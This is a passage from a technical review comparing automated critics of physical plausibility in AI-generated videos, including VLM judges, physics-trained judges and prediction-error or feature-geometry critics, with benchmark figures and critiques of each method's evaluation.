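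Part of the improvement may be specific to robots. When Milkey and colleagues repeated the comparison on 926 general videos from VideoPhy-2, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.645 to 0.720, Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.666 to 0.708 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.581 to 0.655. These gains are much smaller than the 20-point jump on robot clips. One likely reason is that robot clips show an obvious task that the robot can fail, so the instruction to ignore success matters more there. The new wording changed both the list of errors and that instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

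The PhysicsLENS results also call for caution because its four generators differ greatly in quality. Knowing which generator made a clip therefore helps predict its human rating, just as knowing the generators predicted many human preferences in IsoVRBench. On the 119 clips whose prompts stated a property that the image didn't show, giving every clip its generator's average rating produced an AUC of 0.72. The team's full system, which combines all ten VLMs with measurements of motion, reached 0.71. It scored 0.67 when it ranked only clips from the same generator, where knowing the generator doesn't help. That is well above chance, so the system does respond to the individual clip. The human ratings also limit what any critic could score, because each clip had only one rating, usually from a single member of the research team.

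Breaking the judgment into steps helps newer models too. *Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) used six generators to make first-person videos of everyday tasks, such as packing a toothbrush and toothpaste into a travel case. Three people scored a sample of the videos. When Gemini 3.7 Flash judged them with a single prompt, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.32.

The same model then divided each task into small steps and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about each. For physics, it first checked whether the objects stayed the same objects, then whether the movement had a valid cause, then the contact, and finally whether things stayed put afterward. The first "no" ended the scoring of that step, so a step in which a toothbrush duplicated itself earned no physics points, even if the toothbrush landed neatly in the case. The correlation rose to 0.69. It was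 0.65 when the model answered every question regardless of earlier failures, so most of the improvement came from asking specific questions.

These figures cover task completion and physics together. For physics alone, the correlation was 0.57 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.51 with GPT-5.6-Terra.

Sanli and colleagues had one model write eight captions for each clip. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used only the captions to answer questions such as whether a nail went into the wood. On 120 videos, its answers correlated with those of people who had watched the clips at 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the video generator. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best VLM that judged the videos directly, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.47.

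Scores stayed highly consistent when Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced the original captioning model. Although this VLM did poorly as a judge, it could still write good descriptions for another model to judge. This suggests that its poor performance came partly from difficulty turning what it detected in a video into a verdict.

Two other VLMs, Video-LLaVA and InternVL3, answered "yes" to almost every question. This is a serious fault in this test because the researchers wrote every question so that "yes" was the right answer for a correct video. Their own method passed a check for the same bias: its share of "yes" answers fell from about 34% to 4% when they paired the questions with the wrong videos. However, the questions cover only whether the intended effect occurred, so a clip in which a nail goes in properly while a cup vanishes in the background could get full marks.

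### What better questions leave unsolved

A better question can only bring out information that the model has already extracted from the frames. Several results suggest that much of the relevant information is missing.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, fitted the questions to each judge rather than only rewording them. A VLM describes the physics errors it detects in a set of videos, and another model sorts the descriptions into categories. The VLM then scores videos on each category, and a regression combines these scores to match human ratings. An editing model drops, merges or redefines categories that don't track the ratings, and repeats the process until nothing improves.

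The tailored categories improved all 16 VLMs tested in June 2026, compared with a fixed set of four categories. The average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.239 to 0.315 on 100 new videos. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking turned on, rose from 0.346 to 0.484. It still ranked the videos only roughly as people did, even with questions built around the errors it could notice and 200 human ratings to calibrate its answers.

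Simple measurements can also find errors that VLMs overlook. Milkey and colleagues tracked points on objects with a method published in 1981 and combined the results with other measures of motion. These measurements alone detected whether a robot clip contained any violation with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the average VLM. One of the most useful measurements was the number of points that disappeared somewhere other than the edge of the picture, as happens when an object vanishes.

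Judges seem more likely to miss an error when no single frame reveals it. Irawan and colleagues inserted errors into real recordings and found that their judge often detected objects that had duplicated or changed identity. It largely missed short jumps in time, which are visible only when consecutive frames are compared.

*PhysicalRealismBench*, a set of 250 pairs of simulated scenes from the AI company Reka, offers some possible explanations. Reka printed a random number on every frame of a video and asked a VLM to list the numbers. The model listed between 80% and 100% of them from the video, and all of them when given the same frames as separate images. It also listed them all from the video when the numbers ran in order, presumably by filling in the ones it had missed. A model that fills gaps this way could easily miss a ball that disappears for one frame.

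Reka also found that VLMs tended to say an object had "left the scene" when it vanished near the edge, even if it hadn't been moving outward. Their judgments improved substantially when the prompt listed each object's position in every frame as text, which suggests that the models could reason about positions but had trouble perceiving them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5% on the benchmark's main measure, F1, which combines the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A reported violation counts only if the judge also identifies the right object and frames, so the model probably noticed more violations than it got credit for.

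Irawan and colleagues recommend giving judges more frames, but extra frames are useful only if the model compares them. Adding frames may work for Gemini 3.7 Flash, though it did not help Gemini 3.0 Pro or GPT-5.2 in Physion-Eval.

Asking judges better questions also hasn't made them strict enough. With the step-by-step method, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave videos from the generator Seedance 2.0 an average of 91.1 out of 100 for physics. It gave 91.6 to real recordings of people failing at the same tasks, where the physics was necessarily correct. People gave the generated videos 63.0 and the real recordings 94.1. These averages may not cover the same clips, but on identical clips the judge's physics scores differed from people's by an average of 29 points.

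Much of the failure on robot clips comes from asking the question directly, since rewording alone raised Qwen3-VL-32B from near chance to 0.75. The failure to catch errors that unfold between frames seems to be a problem of perception, and no rewording tested so far has solved it.

### Newer judges on a single kind of error

The most encouraging result comes from a much narrower task. *Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that let a user steer through a scene. When the user holds down the forward key in front of a wall, most of these generators either carry the camera through the wall or make the wall disappear. In November 2026, the researchers asked four VLMs to find such violations, using one fixed prompt tuned on other videos. For comparison, three people labeled 269 clips, and at least two of them saw a violation in 44.

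The last column below is Youden's J, calculated from the published figures, with clips free of violations in place of real ones.

| Judge | Share of violations found | Share of reports that were correct | J, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 78% | about 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 92% | about 80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | 70% | about 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 71% | about 50 |

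Claude Opus 5.5 found about 40 of the 44 violations and raised about 11 false alarms. On a separate set of videos, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each agreed with a geometric reconstruction of the camera's path about as well as the human labelers agreed with one another.

These scores are far above the 19.1 and 9.8 points of the best judges in Physion-Eval, but the task changed as well as the models. The new judges looked for one named error, usually a large one in the middle of the picture. Noticing that someone has walked through a wall is easier than noticing that melting ice has grown. Still, the result shows that old scores are a poor guide to how well current models answer a specific question.

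It also shows that a specific question isn't enough, since the two open-weight models missed more than 40% of the violations with the same prompt as the other two. Training may require scores for many thousands of clips, and a research group that runs an open-weight judge to save money would be using one of the weaker models.

### Plausible clips that ignore the prompt

Even a judge that always agreed with people about plausibility would miss some of what a robot needs from a video. Milkey and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a property the starting image couldn't show, such as that a tape dispenser was very heavy or that a table was coated to repel liquid. People then rated whether the video looked plausible and, separately, whether it reflected the stated property.

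They rated 47 of the 119 clips mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those did not reflect the property. Of the 28 clips that reflected the property, 15 were implausible for another reason. In one, the heavy dispenser correctly stayed in place, but the robot's hand passed through it.

Some of the 34 low-rated clips (out of 47) may not have contradicted the property, because a clip could also get a low rating if nothing happened to reveal it. One generator, MAGI 4.5B Distill, produced 21 of the 34. Its robots often barely moved, and they completed only 6.7% of the tasks in this group. Without MAGI, half of the plausible clips (13 of 26) still got low ratings.

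The judges did only slightly better than chance, even though the prompt stated both the property and its expected effect. Qwen3-VL-32B had an AUC of 0.57 for judging whether a clip reflected the property, the same as the average of the ten VLMs. Adding the motion measurements raised the average to 0.70, but predicting from the generator alone gave 0.68, so the improvement may come largely from telling the generators apart.

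MAGI's clips also show a weakness in the human ratings. MAGI had the highest average plausibility of the four generators, and it produced the nearly still clip that people rated fully plausible. The raters followed their instructions, but a critic that reproduced their ratings exactly would give the highest average score to the generator whose robots do the least.

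## Judges trained on physics labels

Most of the judges tested so far had no special training on physics errors. Training on labeled examples raises scores, but a judge can score higher without learning to notice impossible events. It may have become more likely to call any video impossible, or it may have learned to recognize generated footage, much as IsoVRBench's trained reward models may have learned to spot traces of editing.

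*VideoPhy* (2024), an early attempt, took a VLM that checked whether real videos matched their captions and trained it further on human ratings of generated videos, including their physical common sense. The follow-up, *VideoPhy-2* (2025), introduced AutoEval, which later papers use as a standard of comparison. AutoEval's correlation with human ratings was 47.4% higher than the best competing judge's on new prompts and 49% higher on videos from new generators. On physical common sense, it was 236% higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's. These gains are relative, so even a large one can leave a modest correlation. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.336 would also be 236%. AutoEval is the judge that gave all three stone-and-nail clips the same score.

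### A stricter judge or a better one

A judge can reject more impossible videos without getting any better at telling them from possible ones. In *PhyDetEx*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) asked the VLM InternVL2.5-26B whether the motion in videos matched the real world. It rejected 65.2% of the impossible videos and accepted 78.0% of the real ones. When they added to the prompt that the video was AI-generated, the model rejected 90.5% of the impossible videos but accepted only 51.5% of the real ones.

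The researchers conclude that VLMs have a latent understanding of physics but don't apply it because they assume videos are real. However, the hint made the model more likely to flag videos of both kinds, and no better at telling them apart. Youden's J was 43 points without the hint and 42 with it.

Training can have the same effect. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two VLMs on 3,482 videos and 19,708 questions and answers about them. The 1,961 real videos came from existing collections. The 1,521 impossible ones were mostly accidental failures by commercial generators or clips from an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos. The team asked whether the video looked real for both real and impossible videos, so that the wording of the question wouldn't give away the answer.

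They also changed how the VLMs process motion. Many VLMs divide each frame into small squares and encode every frame separately. TRAVL adds a step that compares squares within a frame, and another that compares squares in different frames along paths found by CoTracker, a point-tracking program. If a ball rolls across a table, the network compares the squares that contain the ball at successive moments, which should make a sudden jump or change of shape easier to detect. In the larger of the two models, each comparison covers only 4 to 16 of the 64 frames. Motamed and colleagues consider that enough for sudden events, but it would not connect a mug's appearance before and after a long time hidden behind a box.

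ImplausiBench pairs 150 real videos with 150 generated ones that start from the same frame and then break physics. Each pair shares one multiple-choice question with three physically possible outcomes, three impossible ones and "None of the above". To remove clues in the wording, its developers had language models answer without the video and rewrote the options whenever a model did well. In the final version, GPT-4o got about 22% right without the video, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On the Impossible Videos benchmark, it got 51.2% right without the video, compared with 20% for guessing.

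For the main scores, which don't depend on these options, the judge explains in its own words whether the events are possible, and people who have watched the video decide whether the explanation is correct. The table gives these scores for LLaVA-NeXT, the better of the two trained VLMs, along with its results on a separate test in which it only had to label each video. All figures are percentages.

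| Version of LLaVA-NeXT | Impossible videos explained correctly | Real videos explained correctly | Impossible videos labeled correctly | Real videos labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.3 | 98.7 | 10.0 | 98.7 |
| Trained on the same data, without the added steps | 34.0 | 45.3 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| TRAVL | 52.7 | 47.3 | 84.0 | 57.3 |

Before TRAVL training, the model called nearly every video real. After training, it correctly explained far more impossible videos but did worse on real ones, and its total score across all 300 videos fell from 153 to 150. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 212 without TRAVL training. Motamed and colleagues attribute the losses on real videos partly to the limited range of real scenes in the training data.

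The label results are more favorable. J rose from 9 points to 29 with the training data alone and to 41 with the added steps, so the judge became better at separating the two groups. It still rejected 43% of the real videos. It also labeled many more impossible videos correctly than it could explain. One possible reason is that it had learned to recognize generated footage, since every generated video in both the training data and ImplausiBench was impossible and every real one was possible.

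### Impossible or merely generated

In PhyDetEx, Wang and colleagues tried to break this link between "generated" and "impossible". They had a language model rewrite the captions of real videos so that one event in each became impossible while everything else stayed the same. A caption about someone pouring milk into a glass might become one in which the milk flows back up into the carton. They then used HunyuanVideo to make a video from each new caption. A large VLM, told that the videos were generated, discarded any that didn't show the impossible event.

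This produced 2,588 pairs of videos, which the team used to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give a verdict followed by an explanation, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The two videos in a pair show similar scenes, so the judge can't rely on the setting. It can still rely on the look of generated footage, because in these pairs, too, every possible video is real and every impossible one is generated.

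The test is better designed than the training data. Its 250 impossible videos came from ordinary prompts given to Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX, two generators that made none of the training videos. Of its 250 possible videos, 102 were also generated. Training raised the share of impossible videos that the judge recognized from 57.2% to 75.6%, and the share of possible videos it accepted from 86.4% to 89.2%. J rose from 44 to 65 points.

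These figures show that PhyDetEx does more than detect generated footage. It rejected only 27 possible videos, so it accepted at least 75 of the 102 that were generated, whereas a pure detector of generated footage would have accepted none. In a separate comparison of generators, it called 60% of new HunyuanVideo clips plausible, even though all the impossible videos in PhyDetEx's training set came from HunyuanVideo.

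Part of the improvement may still come from recognizing generated footage. On Impossible Videos, where all the possible videos are real, J rose by 39 points, almost twice as much as on the team's own test. The possible and impossible videos in the team's test may also differ in quality, because 195 of the 250 impossible ones came from a small version of Wan, while Wang and colleagues describe the generated possible ones as high-quality. A judge that marked down poor-looking clips would therefore have done fairly well. However, PhyDetEx gave the small version of Wan the highest plausibility score of the open-weight generators compared, which is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers think that version scored well because it produces simpler actions.

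The judge's explanations also improved, from 1.66 to 4.24 out of 5, as scored by a language model that compared them with human-written ones. They are still sometimes wrong. For a video of a boat staying still in a strong current, PhyDetEx correctly classified the scene as impossible, but its explanation described the boat as moving upstream.

### Thirteen laws and a misleading average

A single verdict doesn't show which law a video breaks. In *PhyGround* (May 2026), Lin, Akbari and colleagues had people score videos separately on each of 13 physical laws. Six concern solid objects (gravity, inertia, momentum, collisions, materials and whether objects pass through each other), five concern liquids, and two concern shadows and reflections. The raters also scored how well each video matched its prompt, whether events happened in a plausible order, and whether objects persisted unchanged.

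Eight generators each made 250 videos, one per prompt. The team recruited 459 annotators, mostly students earning extra credit, who each rated about 13 videos from 1 to 5. It then excluded 107 for careless ratings, such as giving every question the same score. When two of the remaining annotators rated the same two videos from one prompt and neither scored them equally, they agreed on the better one 73% of the time.

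Lin and colleagues used these ratings to train a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which they called PhyJudge-9B. Its prompt breaks each law into two or three questions about visible events, such as "Does liquid appear from nowhere with no visible source?" The human raters didn't receive these questions. Lin and colleagues trained the model on videos from seven of the generators and tested it on videos from the eighth, Veo 3.1.

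The paper's main result is a relative bias of 3.3% for PhyJudge-9B, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model, 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The formula is:

relative bias = |judge's average score − people's average score| / people's average score

The researchers calculate this bias separately for each law and each general quality, then average the results. It measures whether a judge is too generous or too harsh overall, not how accurate it is on individual clips. If people give one clip a 1 and another a 5, and the judge reverses those scores, both averages are 3 and the bias is zero, even though the judge is off by four points on each clip.

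A judge could also do well on this measure without watching the videos. Judging from the published averages, one that always gave the average human score for the seven training generators would have a bias of about 15% on Veo 3.1, slightly better than Gemini's. PhyJudge-9B's bias is much lower, at 3.3%, so its scores do reflect that people rate Veo's videos higher than those of most other generators. But the main results don't show whether it can tell good Veo clips from bad ones, which it would need to do to choose or reward clips.

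The paper compares individual scores for 13 clips, but Lin and colleagues chose them because PhyJudge-9B was close to the human score while Gemini was at least two points away. Ten of the clips came from generators in the training data. The human scores may not always be right either, and a judge trained on human ratings also learns from whatever the raters overlook. In one clip, a chef pours liquid from a bowl. Gemini flagged that the bowl stayed full, while people gave the flow a perfect score.

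The specific questions reduced bias. Without them, a version of PhyJudge-9B trained on the same data had a bias of 8.9%, and Gemini's bias rose to 29.0%.

### Violations in robot videos

In *WorldPhy* (November 2026), Chu, Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on individual judgments. They used Cosmos 3, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0 to make about 2,000 robot videos from 300 tasks, each with an instruction and a starting image. Four annotators with robotics experience marked each video pass or fail on six physical criteria and on whether it followed the instruction. GPT-6 Astra drafted an explanation for each failure, and people checked it. After discarding unreliable items, the team had more than 12,000 ratings.

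The judge, WorldPhyReward, is also a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Chu and colleagues noticed during training that it tended to overlook subtle violations, so they doubled the weight of the parts of an answer that concern a violation. Training then penalized a missed violation more than a false alarm. The change raised accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7%.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 200 videos that the team had kept out of training.

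| Criterion | WorldPhyReward | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing appears, vanishes or changes identity | 75.8 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| Shapes and materials stay plausible | 76.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 |
| Joints and connections hold | 79.3 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 78.8 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| Objects move because something touches them | 69.5 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
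| Support, falling and collisions look right | 65.8 | 69.0 | 60.8 |
| The robot follows the instruction | 69.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| All criteria | 73.7 | 71.1 | 66.8 |

A judge that marked every criterion as satisfied would be right 56.4% of the time. It would also get an F1 of 72%, because "satisfied" is the positive class in the paper's F1 scores. WorldPhyReward's 78.8% is less impressive next to that 72%.

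The trained judge's overall lead over Gemini is small for a test of 200 videos. It is clearest for vanishing objects and for solid objects that pass through each other. The two are practically equal on cause and effect, and Gemini leads on support and motion. The paper doesn't give a score for the untrained nine-billion-parameter model, so the gain from training is uncertain. The closest comparison is an untrained Qwen3.5 model three times as large, which scored 57.1%.

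WorldPhyReward may also barely distinguish contact errors from support errors. When Chu and colleagues used it to rate 13 generators, its average scores on these two criteria never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points and were identical for four generators. The two errors often occur together, as when a cup rises beside a gripper that isn't holding it, so the human labels may have done little to train the judge to tell them apart.

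### Performance outside the training data

A judge used in training will have to score generators, scenes and errors that its labels didn't cover. Doing well on new prompts doesn't guarantee that it will do well on a different kind of video. AutoEval did well on new prompts and new generators in its own paper, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of WorldPhy's robot videos. WorldPhyReward's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but it was trained on the same 300 tasks.

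The four newer papers tested this to different degrees.

| Judge | New generators | New scenes | New laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVL | Partly: some appear in both training and test, with no separate scores | Yes | Not tested separately |
| PhyDetEx | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately |
| PhyJudge-9B | Yes, but only for average scores | No, the same 250 prompts | No, the same 13 |
| WorldPhyReward | Yes, on 50 pairs of videos | No, the same 300 tasks | No, the same six criteria |

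Judges seem to have the least trouble with new generators. WorldPhyReward matched people's preferences on 39 of 50 pairs of videos from generators in its training data and on 38 of 50 from others, such as Kling 3.0 and HunyuanVideo. Fifty pairs are too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points, and some preferences may reflect the generators' general quality. People also chose the better video overall, which is easier than finding a physical error.

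PhyDetEx provides the best evidence about how judges handle new scenes, because its generated test videos came from prompts written by ordinary users. PhyJudge-9B and WorldPhyReward could have learned which tasks usually go wrong. PhyJudge-9B had trained on human ratings of up to seven other videos for each test prompt, so it could have learned that videos of a certain collision are almost always wrong and given a new one a low score without detecting the error.

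No paper tested its judge on a physical law left out of training. Such a test could remove every example of objects passing through each other, then check whether the judge notices a hand going through a table. Motamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which VLMs trained on a narrow area of physics, such as falling blocks, didn't do better in broader settings. On the existing tests, a judge that has learned to recognize common generator errors would get the same scores as one that has learned how objects behave.

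## Critics that measure prediction error or feature geometry

Predictive critics score a clip by how well a network can predict it, and related critics measure how smoothly an image encoder's features change from frame to frame. Unlike VLM judges, these critics can't misinterpret a question, but they also can't be instructed to count only physical errors.

### Predicting the next half-second

*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, published in January 2026, turns V-JEPA 2 into a critic called WMReward. It scores a clip in four steps:

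1. The encoder turns eight consecutive frames into lists of numbers, called features.
2. The predictor uses these to estimate the features of the next eight frames.
3. The encoder processes all 16 frames, which gives the actual features of the last eight.
4. The program compares the estimated and actual features using cosine similarity, then moves eight frames along and repeats.

The clip's surprise score is

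surprise = average over all windows of (1 − cosine similarity)

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 in three windows and 0.5 in a fourth, where a cup vanishes. The surprise is 0.2. A clip with a similarity of 0.8 throughout gets the same score, so averaging can hide a short violation among ordinary frames.

The critic also uses a short window, which is eight frames, or half a second, in the setting behind the paper's main selection results. If a cup passes behind a box for a full second, the frames that showed it have left the window by the time it should reappear. The predictor then has no information about the cup, so the cup's absence adds no surprise. Other settings, with up to a full second of context, gave similar results.

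WMReward can select the least surprising of several clips or steer a clip during generation, without changing the generator's weights. To steer, it estimates the finished clip from the unfinished one, calculates which small changes would lower the surprise, and nudges the generator toward them.

The paper tests this on Physics-IQ, which scores a generated continuation by how closely its motion and appearance match a recording of the real event. The table shows the scores when each critic chose among 16 clips.

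| Generator and its input | No selection | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | WMReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM, one image | 27.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| MAGI-1, one image | 29.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan 2.2, one image | 38.3 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2, one image | 42.3 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| MAGI-1, three seconds of video | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

WMReward improved every generator by four to seven points, while the VLM judges did little or made things worse. But the judges had only seven and eight billion parameters and answered one broad question about whether the video showed good physics. Milkey and colleagues found that such questions elicit much less than a list of specific errors does, so the comparison doesn't show that WMReward beats a well-prompted judge.

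Nearly all the gain came from selection. Steering alone changed the scores by at most 0.2 points and took about five times as long as ordinary generation. Combining the two raised MAGI-1's score on video input to 62.0 but slightly lowered its score on image input.

Human viewers noticed a smaller difference. Five annotators compared ordinary clips with clips that WMReward had steered and selected. Excluding ties, they judged WMReward's clips more physically plausible in 54.9% of comparisons for MAGI-1 on Physics-IQ and 59.3% on text prompts. For vLDM, the figures were 53.1% and 56.2%. The paper also reports higher figures, such as 69.6% instead of 59.3%, which it says count each tie as half a win. Counting ties that way can only move a result toward 50%, so at least one set of figures doesn't follow the stated formula.

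### A generator's own prediction error

A video generator already contains a predictor, because it learned to recover clips from noise. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) use this predictor to test what generators have learned about physics. They add the same random noise to a possible clip and an impossible one, then have the generator predict the noise in each. Its average error on a clip over several noise levels is the denoising loss. A low loss roughly means that the generator assigns the clip a high probability, so a generator that has learned physics should have a lower loss on the possible clip. Its error rate is the share of pairs in which it doesn't.

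The loss also depends on textures, lighting and other factors, so Yuan and colleagues rendered both clips with the same camera, lighting, materials and shapes. Their 12 scenarios include colliding balls, swinging pendulums, draped cloth, running water and moving shadows. In an impossible clip, a ball might bounce too high or a shadow might disappear.

The best of 12 generators, Hunyuan T2V, averaged an error rate of 43.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Error rates varied widely between scenarios. Wan 2.1's 14-billion-parameter model was wrong on only 13.3% of pendulum pairs but 64.0% of river pairs. On waving cloth, eight of the 12 generators had error rates between 77% and 84%, so they ranked the impossible clip above the possible one far more often than guessing would. The impossible cloth may have been easier to denoise, since matching the appearance of two clips doesn't make their motion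 equally easy to predict.

*Proprio* (Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error as a critic, so that a generator ranks its own clips. In a small check that paired real videos with a generator's failed versions of them, the generator's error was lower on the real video in 82.2% of pairs. This is encouraging, because one might expect a generator to predict its own output best, but real and generated videos also differ in ways unrelated to physics.

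Static regions, such as a wall, can dominate an error averaged over the whole picture, so Hassan and colleagues gave moving regions more weight. When Hunyuan Video chose among 16 of its own clips, this weighting raised its Physics-IQ score from 33.7 to 36.1. On the same clips, WMReward reached 34.8 and a random choice scored 31.6. On two other generators, the best version of Proprio scored less than half a point higher than WMReward. People who compared a clip that Proprio ranked high with one that it ranked low found the high-ranked clip more physically plausible 67.3% of the time.

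### The path through an image encoder

*GEOPHYS*, from June 2026, uses image encoders, which are networks that process one frame at a time and were mostly trained on still images. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, so a video becomes a path through that space. The paper's hypothesis is that ordinary motion makes a fairly smooth path, while a violation of physics makes the path jump or bend.

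GeoPhys, the paper's method, measures five things about the path:

- how much its speed (the distance between successive points) varies
- how sharply it turns on average
- how much the turning angle varies
- how abruptly its speed or direction changes
- how far each new point is from where a simple linear formula, applied to the previous points, would put it

A ball that rolls steadily moves the point a similar distance each frame. If the ball disappears, the point may jump. For each of four encoders, the team used the measure that worked best on a separate set of LikePhys clips. Two encoders are general-purpose networks, and two imitate parts of the primate visual system.

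The table gives the percentage of pairs in which GeoPhys picked out the impossible video.

| Version | LikePhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each encoder alone | 77.6 to 80.8 | 58.8 to 61.7 |
| Majority vote of the four | 90.9 | 77.5 |
| Verdict of the most confident encoder | 98.3 | 93.3 |

The combination's 93.3% on IntPhys 2 would be close to the 96.4% that people achieved, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by difficulty. There, the combination scored 85.3% on easy scenes, 92.0% on medium ones and 89.9% on hard ones, which can't average to 93.3% because all three are lower. Each encoder alone scored between 50.0% and 62.0% in the same breakdown.

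It is also surprising that four encoders that are barely better than guessing combine so well. If a pair counted as solved whenever at least one encoder was right, four coin flips would score 15/16, or 93.75%. The paper describes a different rule, in which only the most confident encoder decides, but its results are about what coin flips would score under the first rule.

The scores for single encoders are a safer guide. They are good on LikePhys, where a simple classifier trained on features from one of the same encoders got 62.4%, so the shape of the path seems to carry information that this classifier missed. On IntPhys 2 they are only modestly above chance, and the paper reports them for whichever layer of each encoder did best on that benchmark.

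GeoPhys also gives a video the same score whether it is played forward or backward, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The reversed video traces the same path in the opposite direction, with the same speeds and bends, so a glass shattering scores the same as fragments assembling themselves into a glass.

A comparison with human brain recordings suggests another weakness. It used scenes in which objects pass behind a screen, and a brain signal that rises with the number of objects a person is keeping in mind. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high, but the path's speed in one encoder fell toward zero. After the objects should have reappeared, the speed was higher than normal if an extra one had come out and lower than normal if one was missing, so it followed the number of visible objects. GeoPhys scores the variation in this encoder's speed, so it may not have this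 weakness, but a critic that only penalized high speed would score the video in which an object vanished higher.

### Regular motion or little motion

These critics may succeed because they have captured how real objects move, or because they give high ratings to whatever is easy to predict, including a scene in which nothing happens. A perfectly still video gets the best possible result on two of GeoPhys's measures, acceleration and variation in speed, because both are zero.

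The Physics-IQ results are evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation. Three of the benchmark's four components measure whether things move in the same places, at the same times or by the same amount as in the real recording, and a frozen clip has no motion to match. When WMReward selected clips from MAGI-1, the overlap in both place and time rose from 0.146 to 0.239. But unwanted motion also lowers the overlap, so a critic could improve the score partly by choosing calmer clips.

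*GEOPHYS* measured how much the selected clips move, using VBench's motion score. MAGI-1's clips averaged 0.096 without selection, while those chosen by GeoPhys and by WMReward both averaged 0.040. The paper argues that the critics remove spurious motion. The clips that scored highest on Physics-IQ averaged 0.066, which gives some support to that argument. The critics' choices moved even less, although the gap between 0.040 and 0.066 is small enough to be chance.

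The WMReward paper checked whether selection harmed video quality. Its six measures cover the consistency of the subject and background, smoothness, flicker, sharpness and aesthetics. None measures the amount of motion, so a still video could do well on all of them. On text prompts, an automatic judge passed more of MAGI-1's steered and selected clips on physics (33.1%, up from 25.0%) but fewer on matching the prompt (44.8%, down from 54.4%). The paper attributes the drop to V-JEPA 2 never receiving the prompt, but the same pattern could also arise if less happens in the clips. Human raters, however, found no loss in how well the clips matched their prompts.

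This problem also arises when training on these scores. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that a reward based on V-JEPA 2's predictions "tends to favor static but high-quality predictions", and adds a penalty for stillness.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, tried to correct the score itself. Some scenes are harder to predict than others even when nothing moves, so a clip can get a low surprise score just because its picture is simple. SPAR freezes a clip's first and middle frames, repeats each to make a short still video, and measures how well V-JEPA 2 predicts those. Its basic score is

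score = error on the still versions − error on the clip itself

Suppose clip A has a prediction error of 0.30 and its still versions have an error of 0.32, while clip B has an error of 0.35 and its still versions 0.41. WMReward selects A because its error is lower. SPAR selects B because it scores the gap between the two errors, which is 0.02 for A and 0.06 for B. In one Physics-IQ scene, a statue should turn on a rotating base. WMReward and GeoPhys both selected a clip in which the statue hardly moved, while SPAR selected one in which the statue turned and its shadow changed.

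With this correction, clips no longer gain an advantage from having an easy picture, but they may still gain one from being still. A completely still clip is identical to its own still version, so its basic score is zero. A moving clip scores better only if V-JEPA 2 predicts its motion better than it predicts the frozen frames. The paper doesn't report how much SPAR's chosen clips move.

The full version gives more weight to errors concentrated in small areas and makes two adjustments for time. Zhang and colleagues compared the critics on three clips per prompt from the generator MiniMax-H3. Physics-IQ Verified is a revised version of Physics-IQ, and the other two benchmarks use text prompts and automatic judges.

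| Selection rule | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.6 | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| GeoPhys | 42.6 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| WMReward | 42.9 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SPAR, basic | 43.5 | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| SPAR, full | 44.5 | 65.0 | 62.8 |
| SPAR, still versions only | 40.8 | 63.8 | 62.8 |

The last row is a control that scores only the frozen frames, without using motion. It beat WMReward on both text benchmarks and tied with the full SPAR on one, so on these clips a higher score on a text benchmark is poor evidence that a critic can judge motion. The differences are also tiny. For example, 62.8% and 61.1% on VideoPhy-2 Hard are 113 and 110 successful clips out of 180. Physics-IQ is more informative because all the clips for a scene start from the same image. On that benchmark, the control did no better than choosing at random.

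SPAR's lead on Physics-IQ is uncertain. The full version has four adjustable coefficients, and the paper's search over their values used the same three benchmarks. With the coefficients unchanged and three clips from a different generator, Wan 2.2, SPAR scored 31.6, WMReward 31.7 and GeoPhys 32.2. With seven clips, SPAR scored highest at 33.8, compared with 33.5 for WMReward and 33.1 for GeoPhys.

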